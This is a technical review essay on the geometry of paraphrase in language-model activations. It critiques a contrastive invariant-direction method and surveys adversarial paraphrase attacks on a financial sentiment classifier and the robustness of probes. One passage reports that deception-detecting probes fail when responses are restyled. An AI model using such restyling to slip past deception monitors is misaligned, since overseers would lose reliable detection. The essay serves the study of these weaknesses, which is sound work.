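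Statisticians had used similar methods before. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) extends PCA from one dataset to two, and finds directions in which a target dataset varies a lot and a background dataset varies little. It maximises the target variance minus α times the background variance, where the analyst chooses α. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) replaces the subtraction with a ratio. With the paraphrases as the background, this gives the same directions as the equation above.

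If a variant changes the network's input by a small amount δ, the activation changes by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. The paraphrase covariance S_sp is then about JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the input changes that the paraphrases make. S_sc has the same form, with Σ computed from the meaning-changing variants instead. A high ratio in a direction would mean that the network passes on changes in meaning and suppresses changes in wording in that direction. But this approximation uses one Jacobian for all the variants, so they all have to be close to the anchor. Half of the meaning-changing variants are about unrelated subjects, so the approximation is unlikely to work for them.

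### An example with three directions

Suppose an activation has three coordinates that vary independently, and ε is 0.0001.

| Direction | Variance under paraphrase | Variance under meaning change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |

PCA on the meaning-changing variants would pick A, the direction of largest variance, although paraphrases vary almost as much along it. B looks like the kind of direction we want. The contrastive method picks C, along which even changes of meaning barely move the activation.

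C might be a truly invariant direction, or the few sampled paraphrases might happen not to vary along it. If the true paraphrase variance along C were 0.001, C's ratio would be about 9 and B would rank first.

The ranking also depends on ε. At ε = 0.01, the ratios are 1.1, 9.1 and 1, so the method picks B. At ε = 10, they are 0.31, 0.10 and 0.001, so it picks A, as PCA does. The subtraction method's choice similarly depends on α. It picks A when α is below about 0.87, C when α is above 9.9, and B in between.

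### What happens with ten paraphrases

The real experiments use ten paraphrases to compute the matrix S_sp, and ε is typically one ten-thousandth of its average diagonal entry. With so few paraphrases, most directions are like C.

For example, suppose the paraphrase differences have a total variance of 1. The average diagonal entry is then 1/4,096, and ε is about 0.000000024. A direction like B, with a paraphrase variance of 0.1 and a meaning-change variance of 1, still has a ratio of 10. A direction with no variance across the ten paraphrases and a meaning-change variance of only 0.01 has a ratio of about 410,000. Ten difference vectors span at most ten dimensions, so at least 4,086 of the 4,096 dimensions have no paraphrase variance in the sample.

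In practice, the method comes close to discarding the directions spanned by the ten paraphrases and applying PCA to what is left of the meaning-changing differences. In this limit, changing ε rescales the eigenvalues but hardly affects the directions, which fits the authors' report that their results are insensitive to ε within a reasonable range. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) describes the same limit for the subtraction method when α is very large.

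How well this works depends on whether ten paraphrases are representative. If paraphrases varied equally in 100 directions, discarding ten of those directions would remove only about 10% of the variation in new paraphrases. The invariant directions therefore have to be tested on paraphrases that were not used to find them, as Dasgupta and colleagues do.

With a small ε, rescaling the activations could also change which directions the method selects. This is because ε adds the same amount to every direction in the model's original coordinates and makes up nearly all of the denominator for the leading directions. If ε were zero and both variances were positive, multiplying all the activations by an invertible matrix would leave the eigenvalues unchanged. Using a ratio would then answer Picozzi's objection that such a change alters ordinary distances without altering what the model does.

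### Why the nuisance part can still contain meaning

Even if the semantic and nuisance directions together span the tangent space, they need not be orthogonal, and this affects what the method finds.

Suppose paraphrases move an activation along (1, 0) and changes of meaning move it along (1, 1). The ratio of meaning-changing to paraphrase variation is highest along (0, 1), where paraphrases have no effect. This invariant direction is perpendicular to the paraphrase direction and differs from the direction in which changes of meaning move the activation. Projecting the step (1, 1) onto the invariant direction gives (0, 1) and leaves a remainder of (1, 0). Half of the squared length of a pure change of meaning therefore ends up in the nuisance part, which is supposed to contain only wording.

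The nuisance part contains no information about meaning only if the semantic and nuisance directions are perpendicular, and rescaling the coordinates can make them no longer perpendicular. More data would not remove this dependence on scaling.

### The sentences

Dasgupta and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned or chat models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using 410 sentences in ten groups. Each group covers one subject, such as cats, France or calculus, and has one anchor sentence, 20 paraphrases of it and 20 variants that change its meaning. They used ten paraphrases and ten meaning-changing variants from each group to find the directions, and the rest for testing.

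Half of the meaning-changing variants are "easy" and replace one part of the anchor. For example, "What is the official language of France?" becomes a question about France's national currency. The other half are "hard" and concern something unrelated, such as the longest river in South America. The authors acknowledge that the dataset is small and doesn't cover the full range of meanings in natural language.

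The two kinds of variant are sometimes hard to tell apart. One anchor is a request to describe the cognitive benefits of regular meditation. The dataset counts a question about the "mental effects" of meditation as a paraphrase and one about its "psychological benefits" as a change of meaning.

Paraphrases and meaning-changing variants also differ in punctuation. The paper prints two of each from every group. Of the 20 paraphrases, nine switch between a question mark and a full stop, usually because a question became an instruction such as "Identify" or "Explain". None of the 20 meaning-changing variants makes this switch. The experiments use last-token vectors, so the token being compared often changes in a paraphrase but often stays the same when the meaning changes.

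A sentence's final punctuation mark is a reasonable place to look for its meaning. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that a full stop's vector encodes the whole sentence before it. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) found that punctuation tokens carry a surprising amount of context.

How much information the vectors at punctuation tokens carry depends on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the experimenters set nearly every vector in its later layers to zero but kept those of the full stops and question marks. In a Gemma model, the punctuation vectors were sufficient at only three layers, and they were not both sufficient and necessary at any layer. In their study of grammar and meaning, Acevedo and colleagues informally tried last-token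 vectors and found patterns similar to those from several tokens, but with a weaker signal.

### Thirty-two directions from ten sentences

A covariance matrix built from ten difference vectors has variance in at most ten directions, or nine if we first subtract the vectors' mean. With ten meaning-changing variants, at most ten generalised eigenvalues can therefore be above zero. The main experiments keep 32 directions, so at least 22 of them have an eigenvalue of zero and are arbitrary.

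Pooling the ten groups would solve this, because 100 meaning-changing variants are enough to define 32 directions. But Dasgupta and colleagues write that each group defines its own invariant directions, and they do not describe any pooling.

This makes two other parts of the paper puzzling. One is a graph of 32 eigenvalues per layer on a logarithmic scale, which the paper presents as an example from a single group. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, so at least 22 of the lines would show only rounding error.

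The other is how they choose layers. In the main text, they divide each eigenvalue by the sum of the positive ones at its layer, and for some experiments they pick the layer where the top 32 make up the largest share of that sum. With at most ten positive eigenvalues, that share is 100% at every layer. An appendix gives a different rule for the exchange experiments, which use the four layers with the largest leading eigenvalue. That rule can distinguish layers even without pooling.

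The leading eigenvalue grew with depth, which suggests that changes of meaning become larger relative to paraphrases, at least in directions where the ten paraphrases don't vary. Longer activations in later layers don't alone explain this growth, because ε grows in proportion to the paraphrase variance.

The authors also repeated the exchanges with k = 1, 10 and 32, got nearly the same results, and concluded that the invariant structure has few dimensions. The agreement between 10 and 32 is unsurprising if the 22 extra directions are arbitrary. The agreement between 1 and 10 is more interesting, because a single coordinate is unlikely to encode whether a sentence asks about a currency, a capital or a river. It might instead encode something cruder, such as how far the sentence is from the anchor's subject.

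### Do differences between topics avoid the nuisance part?

Dasgupta and colleagues averaged the activations in each group and took the difference Δ between the averages of two groups. They then measured the share of its squared length that falls in the nuisance part:

E = ‖(I − UUᵀ)Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The share was between 1.05% and 2.31% in all nine models. A random set of 32 directions out of 4,096 would leave 99.2% of a vector in the nuisance part, so the result would show a very strong concentration.

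In a layer-by-layer comparison on one pair of groups, the contrastive method left at most 1.4% in the nuisance part. PCA with the same number of directions left 26% to 73% at every layer after layer 0. The authors take this gap as evidence that the contrast between paraphrases and changes of meaning matters.

Yet the gap can't arise from the procedure the paper describes. Each group has 21 sentences for finding directions, and their activations differ in at most 20 dimensions. With k = 32, PCA keeps all 20. The contrastive directions with positive eigenvalues are combinations of the same differences, so they lie inside the space PCA keeps and can't capture anything PCA misses. The remaining 22 or so contrastive directions are arbitrary, and 22 random directions would capture only about 0.5% of Δ. The two methods may have used different sentences or a different k, or the figures may be wrong.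 The Llama results also stop after 16 layers, although Llama-3-8B has 32, so a smaller model may have produced them.

At layer 0, both methods have a nuisance share of 0.0000 in all five models compared. If layer 0 holds the token embeddings, the last token's vector there identifies only the final punctuation mark, so two groups differ only in how many of their sentences end in question marks. The perfect score then has nothing to do with semantics, because either the method classed punctuation as meaning or the two averages were identical and the ratio was undefined.

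A few very large coordinates could also produce a low nuisance share. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found a handful of extreme values at particular tokens, including the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these values are often several orders of magnitude above normal in the middle layers and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. The activation vectors containing them therefore all point in nearly the same direction.

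Suppose one coordinate differs by 300 between two groups and the other 4,095 differ by 0.5 each. A method that captured only the large coordinate would leave 1.1% of the squared length in the nuisance part, whatever that coordinate represents. Such a large difference could arise when one group has more sentences that end in full stops, depending on the model and how the prompt begins. *House of Cards* (2024) found extreme values at the first full stop in Mistral-7B, but they disappeared from that position when a special beginning-of-text token came first.

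PCA's high nuisance share is evidence against this explanation, because if the coordinate varies within the group, PCA should find a direction with such large variance. But that result is in doubt. Repeating the measurement with identical final punctuation, and again without the largest coordinates, would settle the question more directly.

The measurement also tests only half of the prediction. If the split is real, new paraphrases should move the activation mostly within the nuisance part. Without measuring how much of their movement falls there, a low E could mean that the 32 directions capture most differences of any kind.

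### Exchanging parts of activations

The exchange experiments test how the directions affect the model's next-token predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues take the last-token vector of the anchor, replace its invariant part with that of another sentence, the donor, and run the remaining layers. They then compute the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the new ones. In a second version, they replace the nuisance part instead.

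The table shows the range over the nine models when the donor comes from the same group as the anchor.

| Donor | Invariant part replaced | Nuisance part replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Meaning-changing variant | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |

If a model initially gave two tokens a probability of 50% each, a KL divergence of 0.04 would correspond to a shift to 64% and 36%, 0.13 to 74% and 26%, and 0.37 to 86% and 14%.

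The paper's best evidence is that when the researchers exchanged the invariant part, meaning-changing donors had 8 to 10 times the effect of paraphrases in every model. Undersampling alone can't explain this difference, because the donors were not among the sentences used to find the directions. The difference is also specific to the invariant part, since exchanging the nuisance part produced no such difference.

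Exchange tests can reveal what similarity measurements miss. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* used this kind of test on features that a model shares between languages. Training the features to be more similar across languages did not consistently make them more interchangeable.

Still, the results don't establish that the invariant part encodes what a sentence means, because KL divergence measures how much the output changed but not which answer it changed to. If the invariant part does encode meaning, putting the currency question's invariant part into the question about France's official language should change the model's answer from "French" to "the euro". But a broken activation that led to an answer fitting neither question could also give a high KL divergence.

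The paper also leaves unclear how much the contrast with paraphrases contributes. PCA on the meaning-changing variants alone might find directions that work nearly as well, and the paper compares its method with PCA only on other tasks. The averages combine easy and hard donors. If most of the effect comes from the hard ones, the directions may distinguish France from rivers in South America without distinguishing France's language from its currency.

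Replacing the nuisance part with that of a paraphrase changed the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part. This counts against the idea that nuisance directions don't matter, and Dasgupta and colleagues discuss it as their main limitation. They conclude that the nuisance part still contains some meaning, which they attribute to the small sample, the curvature of the manifold and imperfect variants. They describe their method as finding the dominant directions rather than separating the two parts completely.

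Another possible reason is that the nuisance part has 4,064 dimensions, so exchanging it may move the activation further. A model's next token can also depend on wording, since a reply to "Identify the language" may begin differently from a reply to "What is the language". Punctuation probably contributes too. In all nine models, exchanging the nuisance part had a slightly larger effect with a paraphrase than with a meaning-changing variant, which we would expect if paraphrases more often have a different punctuation mark.

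When the authors also used donors from other groups, exchanging the invariant part gave a KL divergence of 0.974 to 0.986, which they present as an even stronger effect than the results above. But the two sets of results seem to be on different scales. Hard donors are about unrelated subjects, much like donors from another group. If hard donors had an effect of about 0.98, the average over easy and hard donors would be at least 0.49, even if the easy ones had no effect, but the reported averages are all below 0.43.

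The nuisance part shows a similar mismatch. With donors from other groups, its KL divergence was at most 0.105, lower than with paraphrase donors in any model. An unrelated question should disturb the model at least as much as a rewording of the same question, so only the comparisons within a group are safe to use.

### Can the invariant part identify a model?

Dasgupta and colleagues also use their directions to identify which model produced a set of activations. They join the invariant parts from selected layers into a signature for each of the nine models. To identify a test model, they compute its signature and pick the reference model whose signature has the highest cosine similarity to it.

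| Test model | Accuracy over nine models and three groups |
|---|---|
| Original | 89.2–96.1% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions | 87.4–94.5% |
| Smaller model trained to imitate the original | 85.8–92.9% |

Guessing would be right 11% of the time. In a separate comparison on four original models, PCA signatures were 84.9% to 87.4% accurate, and the invariant signatures were 94.2% to 96.8% accurate. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on separating meaning from wording.

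The paper presents attribution as validation of its geometric account, but the connection is weak. Models differ in the size, average and spread of their activations for many reasons unrelated to meaning. Successful attribution shows that some of these differences survive the projection. If the invariant part contained only meaning that all the models shared, the models would be harder to tell apart.

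Cosine similarity also cannot directly compare models of different widths, because it requires two vectors with the same number of coordinates. Using the 32 numbers Uᵀz from each layer, as in the paper's visualisations, fixes the mismatch in length, but the numbers are still not comparable because each model has its own matrix U. The first number for Llama and the first number for Falcon measure unrelated directions, and the sign of each is arbitrary. A low similarity between two models would then result from how the signatures are built, whether or not the models represent meaning differently.

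The original model's U can't be applied to its imitator's activations, because Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates and TinyLlama's have 2,048. The paper reports reusing the original directions and layers "without modification" but does not explain how it handles this mismatch.

Five of the nine imitators are copies of the same small model, Phi-3-Mini, trained on the outputs of different teachers. The method reportedly picked the right teacher at least 91% of the time for four of these five, even though we would expect their activations to resemble one another more than they resemble their teachers' activations.

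The results for fine-tuned models are more plausible, because these models keep the original's width and most of its structure. The difficulty of the test depends on how they were trained. One appendix describes updating all of the model's parameters, and another mentions LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and would probably leave the activations closer to the original.

### Separating grammar and meaning by averaging

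The DeepSeek-V3 experiments by Acevedo and colleagues provide independent evidence for a partial separation. They use a grammar vector (the average over sentences with the same grammar) and a meaning vector (the average over translations). Neither requires estimating a ratio in thousands of dimensions.

A linear classifier trained to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech reached 85% accuracy at its best layer. Removing the grammar vector lowered this to 10%, but removing the meaning vector left it at 85%.

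They also removed vectors that belonged to other sentences. With the wrong grammar vector removed, the classifier still reached 81%. With the wrong meaning vector removed, the search for paraphrases succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 66% when the sentence's own was removed. The effects therefore depend mostly on removing the sentence's own vector rather than any typical one. Dasgupta and colleagues could use the same control by exchanging parts of sentences about France along directions found for sentences about bread.

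Removing grammar disturbed the arrangement of sentences by meaning, but removing meaning left the arrangement by grammar largely intact. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that grammar contains information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. If so, no set of nuisance directions could contain all of the grammar without also containing some of the meaning.

Together, the two vectors accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations in the middle layers. The rest could be grammar and meaning that averages don't capture, or other kinds of information. The study did not test whether removing either vector changes the text the model generates.

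## Stress tests: paraphrases that move a representation far

If paraphrasing is a local move, rewording a sentence should usually change neither the model's answer nor the output of classifiers that read its activations. Researchers have found many rewordings that do change these results. Some move the representation far, but a small move can also change a result, and the distance depends on which model is used to measure it.

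### One paraphrase, two distances

Some paraphrases change the label that a financial sentiment classifier gives a sentence, even though a second model places them close to the original. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) analyse this situation using a reference model, which defines how far a paraphrase is from the original, and a target model, whose prediction might change.

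They describe the paraphrases near a given sentence by a vector u of q numbers, with u = 0 for the sentence itself, and assume that both models' representations vary smoothly with u. Text is discrete, so this smoothness is an idealisation, and it applies only around one sentence at a time. They say it is "not a claim that natural-language paraphrases globally form a smooth manifold".

Each model has a Jacobian at u = 0, J_M for the target and J_R for the reference. A small step u moves the target's representation by about J_M u and the reference's by about J_R u. The squared lengths of these moves are uᵀAu and uᵀBu, where

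A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_RᵀJ_R

If a paraphrase is within η of the original, as measured by the reference model, the target's representation can move by at most about η√λ*, where λ* is the largest possible ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu. λ* is a generalised eigenvalue, as in the method of Dasgupta and colleagues, but here it compares two models on the same paraphrases instead of two sets of sentences in one model.

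For example, suppose A = diag(9, 1), B is the identity matrix, and the budget η is 0.1. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate moves the target by √9 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the same step along the second moves it by 0.1. So λ* is 9, and a paraphrase that is 0.1 from the original in one model can be 0.3 away in the other.

The index λ* can change even if the target model stays the same:

| Reference matrix B | λ* | Largest target move for a budget of 0.1 |
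|---|---|---|
| diag(9, 1) | 1 | 0.1 |
| diag(1, 1) | 9 | 0.3 |
| diag(0.25, 1) | 36 | 0.6 |
| diag(0.01, 1) | 900 | 3 |

A high λ* can therefore mean that the target is very sensitive to wording or that the reference misses a difference the target detects. In the second case, the target may be right. Sentence encoders, the usual reference, did little better than chance in Deng's tests on pairs like the two phrases about flights between New York and Florida. If a reference placed these two phrases close together, they would count as paraphrases, and a target that separated them would get a high λ*.

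The choice of coordinates for the paraphrases doesn't affect λ*, but the scale of the activations does. Doubling all the target's activations multiplies λ* by four, so Picozzi's objection to ordinary distances applies to λ* too.

### When the prediction changes

Suppose the target model labels a sentence by the sign of a score w·h + b, where h is its representation and w has length 1. The margin γ is the absolute value of the score, which is also the distance from h to the boundary between the two labels. For a budget η, the largest change in the score is about η√s, where

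s = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw

In the linear approximation, some allowed step changes the label exactly when η√s > γ.

In the example above, with J_M = diag(3, 1) and a margin of 0.2, the score can change by 0.3 if w points along the first coordinate, which is enough to change the label. If w points along the second, the score can change by only 0.1, so the label cannot change even though the representation can still move by 0.3. In general, s never exceeds λ*.

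The ratio Z = γ/√s is the smallest reference distance at which the label can change. It is 0.067 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Unlike λ*, Z stays the same if we multiply the target's activations by an invertible matrix and adjust w to compensate. This answers the objection for the target model, but Z still depends on how we measure distance in the reference model.

As with next-token predictions, a small margin lets a very short move change the label.

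### A test on financial news

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory with FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier with 768 coordinates, as the target and a Sentence-BERT encoder with 384 coordinates as the reference. Their data came from Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial sentences that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral. They sampled 200 sentences on which all annotators agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly.

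They estimated the Jacobians in two ways. The first replaced each token with a weighted mixture of tokens and varied the weights in 32 random directions. The second used a median of 35 generated paraphrases per sentence, all close to the original according to Sentence-BERT, and treated each difference vector as a direction.

| | Token mixtures | Generated paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 190 | 185 |
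| Median ratio of λ* to s | about 110 | about 30 |
| Highest share of labels that could change, according to the linear model | 76% | 97% |

Taking square roots shows that the representation could typically move 5 to 11 times as far as the score could. Most of the longest possible move was therefore in directions that don't affect the score, so a paraphrase can move a representation far without changing the classifier's result.

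With token mixtures, the linear approximation was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the score changed less than predicted, because a mixture can't go further than the tokens it contains. Every generated paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original, roughly eight times the distance at which the approximation began to fail. The approximation held up to 0.03 only from a blurred starting point, in which the original token had just 42% of the weight at each position. With almost pure tokens, it failed at a smaller budget.

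This counts against using the Jacobian at a sentence to predict the effects of its paraphrases. The implications for the tangent claim are less clear, because a mixture of tokens isn't text and the limits on mixtures explain part of the failure.

With the generated paraphrases, the linear model allowed a changed label for up to 97% of sentences, but a search through the paraphrases themselves found one for only 39%. This version of the linear model includes each generated paraphrase's difference vector as one of its directions, so it represents each of those paraphrases exactly. The gap must therefore come from combinations of these vectors, such as half of one minus a third of another. Some combinations may correspond to paraphrases that the generator missed, and others to no sentence.

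A larger search finds more changes. The share rose from 11% with four paraphrases per sentence to 31% with 25, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat a failed search as weak evidence of stability. The number of paraphrases needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with q.

They also tested whether Z predicts which labels change. It had an AUC of 0.91 for predicting whether any paraphrase within the median distance changed the label, and a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest distance at which a paraphrase changed it. However, they calculated Z from the same paraphrases whose effects it was meant to predict. Z also includes the margin, and they don't compare it with the margin alone, so it is unclear how much the geometry adds.

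The observed distance was larger than Z in every case. They attribute this to the same levelling-off they saw with token mixtures, but their construction almost guarantees this result because each generated paraphrase is one of the moves the linear model already allows.

### Correct answers that rewording turns wrong

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, studied factual questions that a language model answers correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. They counted only rewordings that a second language model judged to have kept the meaning. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, a single rewording led to wrong answers on 9.9% of the questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, and on 40.1% of those that the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. The rewordings came from a model trained to produce difficult ones, so ordinary rewordings should cause fewer errors.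 Some of the wrong answers may also be due to rewordings that changed the meaning. On another dataset, human annotators accepted 83% of the rewordings in a small sample, while the main judge accepted 87% overall.

The top answers to many of these questions may have been nearly tied before rewording. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 21% of the original questions correctly. In a separate test with up to eight rewordings per question, Qwen3-8B answered every rewording correctly for 6% of the questions and at least one correctly for 38%. Whether it was right often depended on the wording, as we would expect if small moves in the representation could change the answer. This fits Mabrok's finding that near-ties between next tokens are common.

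Yu and colleagues also measured distances between last-token vectors at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. When they appended the model's answer to each question, rewordings that led to wrong answers were further from the originals than those that led to correct ones. They interpret this as drift in the model's response. But when a rewording leads to a wrong answer, the two texts end differently, and Osman and colleagues found that vectors for different final words usually form separate clouds. The wrong answer could therefore be causing the larger distance, rather than the reverse. Measuring distances between the questions alone would test the short-move claim.

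### The distance depends on which token one reads

Typos are useful for measuring distance because they barely change the meaning and affect a known position. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in 100 prompts and compared activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the affected token, a typo rotated the activation by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length almost unchanged. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

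A typo moved an activation by a larger angle than the 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts in Llama, but the two figures come from different positions. The unrelated prompts were compared at the marker that ends the user's message, where the token is always the same and only the context differs, whereas a typo replaces the token itself.

| Change | Rotation at the changed token | Rotation at the end marker |
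|---|---|---|
| Typo ten tokens before the end marker | 43–56° (three models) | 4.7° |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 24.7° | 7.9° |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 59.9° | 26.4° |

The second row matters for paraphrase experiments that use the last token's vector, because changing a question mark to a full stop rotates the vector at that position by about 25 degrees even if every word stays the same. This switch is common in the dataset of Dasgupta and colleagues, so punctuation could account for a substantial part of the distance between an anchor and its paraphrases there. Reading the activation one token later, at an end marker that is the same for every prompt, would remove about two thirds of the rotation.

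### Do probes keep working when the wording changes?

A probe is a classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If rewording moves activations only along nuisance directions, a linear probe that ignores those directions should work as well on reworded text as on the original.

Most of these studies measure success by AUC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the test examples. If rewording added the same vector to every activation, a linear probe's scores would all shift by the same amount and the AUC would not change, however far the activations had moved from the training data. For the AUC to fall, rewording must shift some activations more than others along the probe's direction, for example by reducing the difference between the two classes or increasing the variation within each class.

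*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, that were told to answer either honestly or deceptively. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on ordinary responses. When the responses were written in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk or formal academic prose, the probes for the largest model performed at chance.

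Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The mean AUC was 0.983 for the largest model and 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The activations therefore still separated the two classes across styles, and the original probes had relied partly on features specific to ordinary responses. This fits a partial split between semantic and nuisance directions. However, the semantic part may be the instruction to lie rather than deception, because the probes did equally well on examples where the model had been told to lie but answered correctly.

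*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports an even larger drop. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probes' AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones, across three kinds of rewording with 106 questions each.

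Two other results cast doubt on Zolfaghari's conclusion that the probe's direction depends on the surface wording. In four of the five models, the same kind of probe had an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU, a different set of questions about school and university subjects. A probe that works on entirely new questions should also work when a few words are replaced with synonyms. The drop was also about the same for substituting words, restructuring sentences and translating them into another language and back, although these should move the activations by different amounts. Some other difference between the tests could explain both results. Testing the same 106 questions in their original wording would help to settle this, but the paper compares the scores on the rewordings with the score on the original dataset. It also doesn't report how far the rewordings moved the activations.

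Milder changes do less damage. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe for correct answers on Qwen2-7B and tested it on new questions, with phrases such as "Simply put" added to the start of the answers. The AUC was 0.926. This shows that the probe doesn't depend on the opening words, but the rest of each answer was unchanged.

### Is the problem distance from the training data?

A probe can fail because its direction no longer fits, or because the property has become harder to read from the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these possibilities by training new probes on statements altered with typos, punctuation noise, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. They used ten models and four datasets.

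Each version's unfamiliarity was measured by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the text's tokens low probabilities. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often the statements' word sequences occurred in those data. A text's perplexity need not correspond to how far its activation lies from other activations.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on simple true and false statements was at least 0.96 before the statements were altered. It fell as perplexity rose, roughly in proportion for typos, punctuation noise and unusual word order. Translation lowered it more without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drop. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, and with a non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the steepest decline of those compared.

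Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are themselves fragile. But a typo in a name can remove information that the model needs to judge a statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes more generally that a lower probe score on new data can mean either that the representation has degraded or that the new inputs contain less information about the property. Fluent paraphrases would avoid most of this problem, but Haller and colleagues didn't test them because it is hard to generate many unusual ones that keep the meaning.

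*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), by contrast, found that the main problem was the probe's direction. Probes could still detect correct answers when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the relation between activations and correctness changed from one kind of data to another. This would not happen if a single semantic direction for correctness were valid everywhere on the manifold, but it could happen if the direction were valid only locally.

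### Projecting text back onto a manifold

If harmful rewordings push a representation off the manifold, moving it back might restore the right prediction. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) tried this for text classifiers, following similar defences for images such as Defense-GAN (2018). It trained a generative network to produce vectors that resemble the embeddings of natural text. For each new input, it searched for a generated vector close to the input's embedding and gave the classifier that vector instead.

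The method relies on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Work on images had already found some that lie on it, and Stutz and colleagues (2019) argued that these are ordinary generalisation errors. Fluent paraphrases raise the same problem. If the surface claim is true, every meaningful sentence has a representation near the manifold, so projection would barely move a paraphrase that changes the label. The defence is more likely to work on text unlike ordinary writing, such as a sentence full of typos.

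More recent work, such as Kumar's training on varied styles, has tried to make models and probes less sensitive to wording without fitting a manifold. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded questions. This raised the share of SimpleQuestions items the model answered correctly in every wording from 6% to 17%. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38% to 35%, so the training made its answers more consistent without teaching it more facts.

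## Small perturbations of activations and how the model responds

In a perturbation experiment, researchers choose the size and direction of the change to an activation, which they can't do by rewording the text. They run a model on a text, change one token's activation at an early layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how far a late activation or the output moves. Small changes often have little effect, up to a size at which the response rises sharply. Later layers could be pulling activations back onto the manifold, but there are other explanations, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between them.

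### Size, length and control directions

Whether a perturbation is small depends on the usual distances between activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report that activations in an early layer of GPT-2 Small have a length of about 56, and that two activations from unrelated texts are about 40 apart.

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes its length as well as its direction. To change only the direction, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the activation h by an angle α:

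h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u

where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to h. The result is 2‖h‖ sin(α/2) away from h, so a rotation of 40 degrees moves the activation by 68% of its length. In their example from GPT-2 Small, the predictions barely changed until about that angle. The typos that David and colleagues studied in larger models caused larger rotations on average.

The choice of control direction matters because the output depends on relatively few directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random step falls in directions with no first-order effect on the output. Almost any structured direction will therefore look special compared with a uniformly random one. Heimersheim and Mendel used a stricter control: random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Steps towards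 another real activation still seemed to have more effect than steps towards these points. Heimersheim and Mendel later lost confidence in this result because Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found baseline effects that might explain most of the difference.

Models can also differ in how they respond to control vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector with controls of the same length that pointed in other directions. Only the steering vector had the intended effect in Llama, but other structured directions also worked in Qwen.

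Measuring the response with KL divergence can create a false plateau, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small step and so starts out flat in any smooth model. Giglemiani and colleagues got step-like KL curves even when they perturbed the final layer, where no later layer could correct the change. They preferred the straight-line distance between late activations, which grows in proportion to a small step.

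### Stable regions with sharp boundaries

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer, A and B. They replaced A with A + s(B − A), raised s from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the last layer's activation hardly moved at first, jumped partway between the two prompts, and then hardly moved again. The paper calls the flat parts stable regions. For more similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the activation moved at a nearly steady rate. The paper concludes that similar prompts probably share a region.

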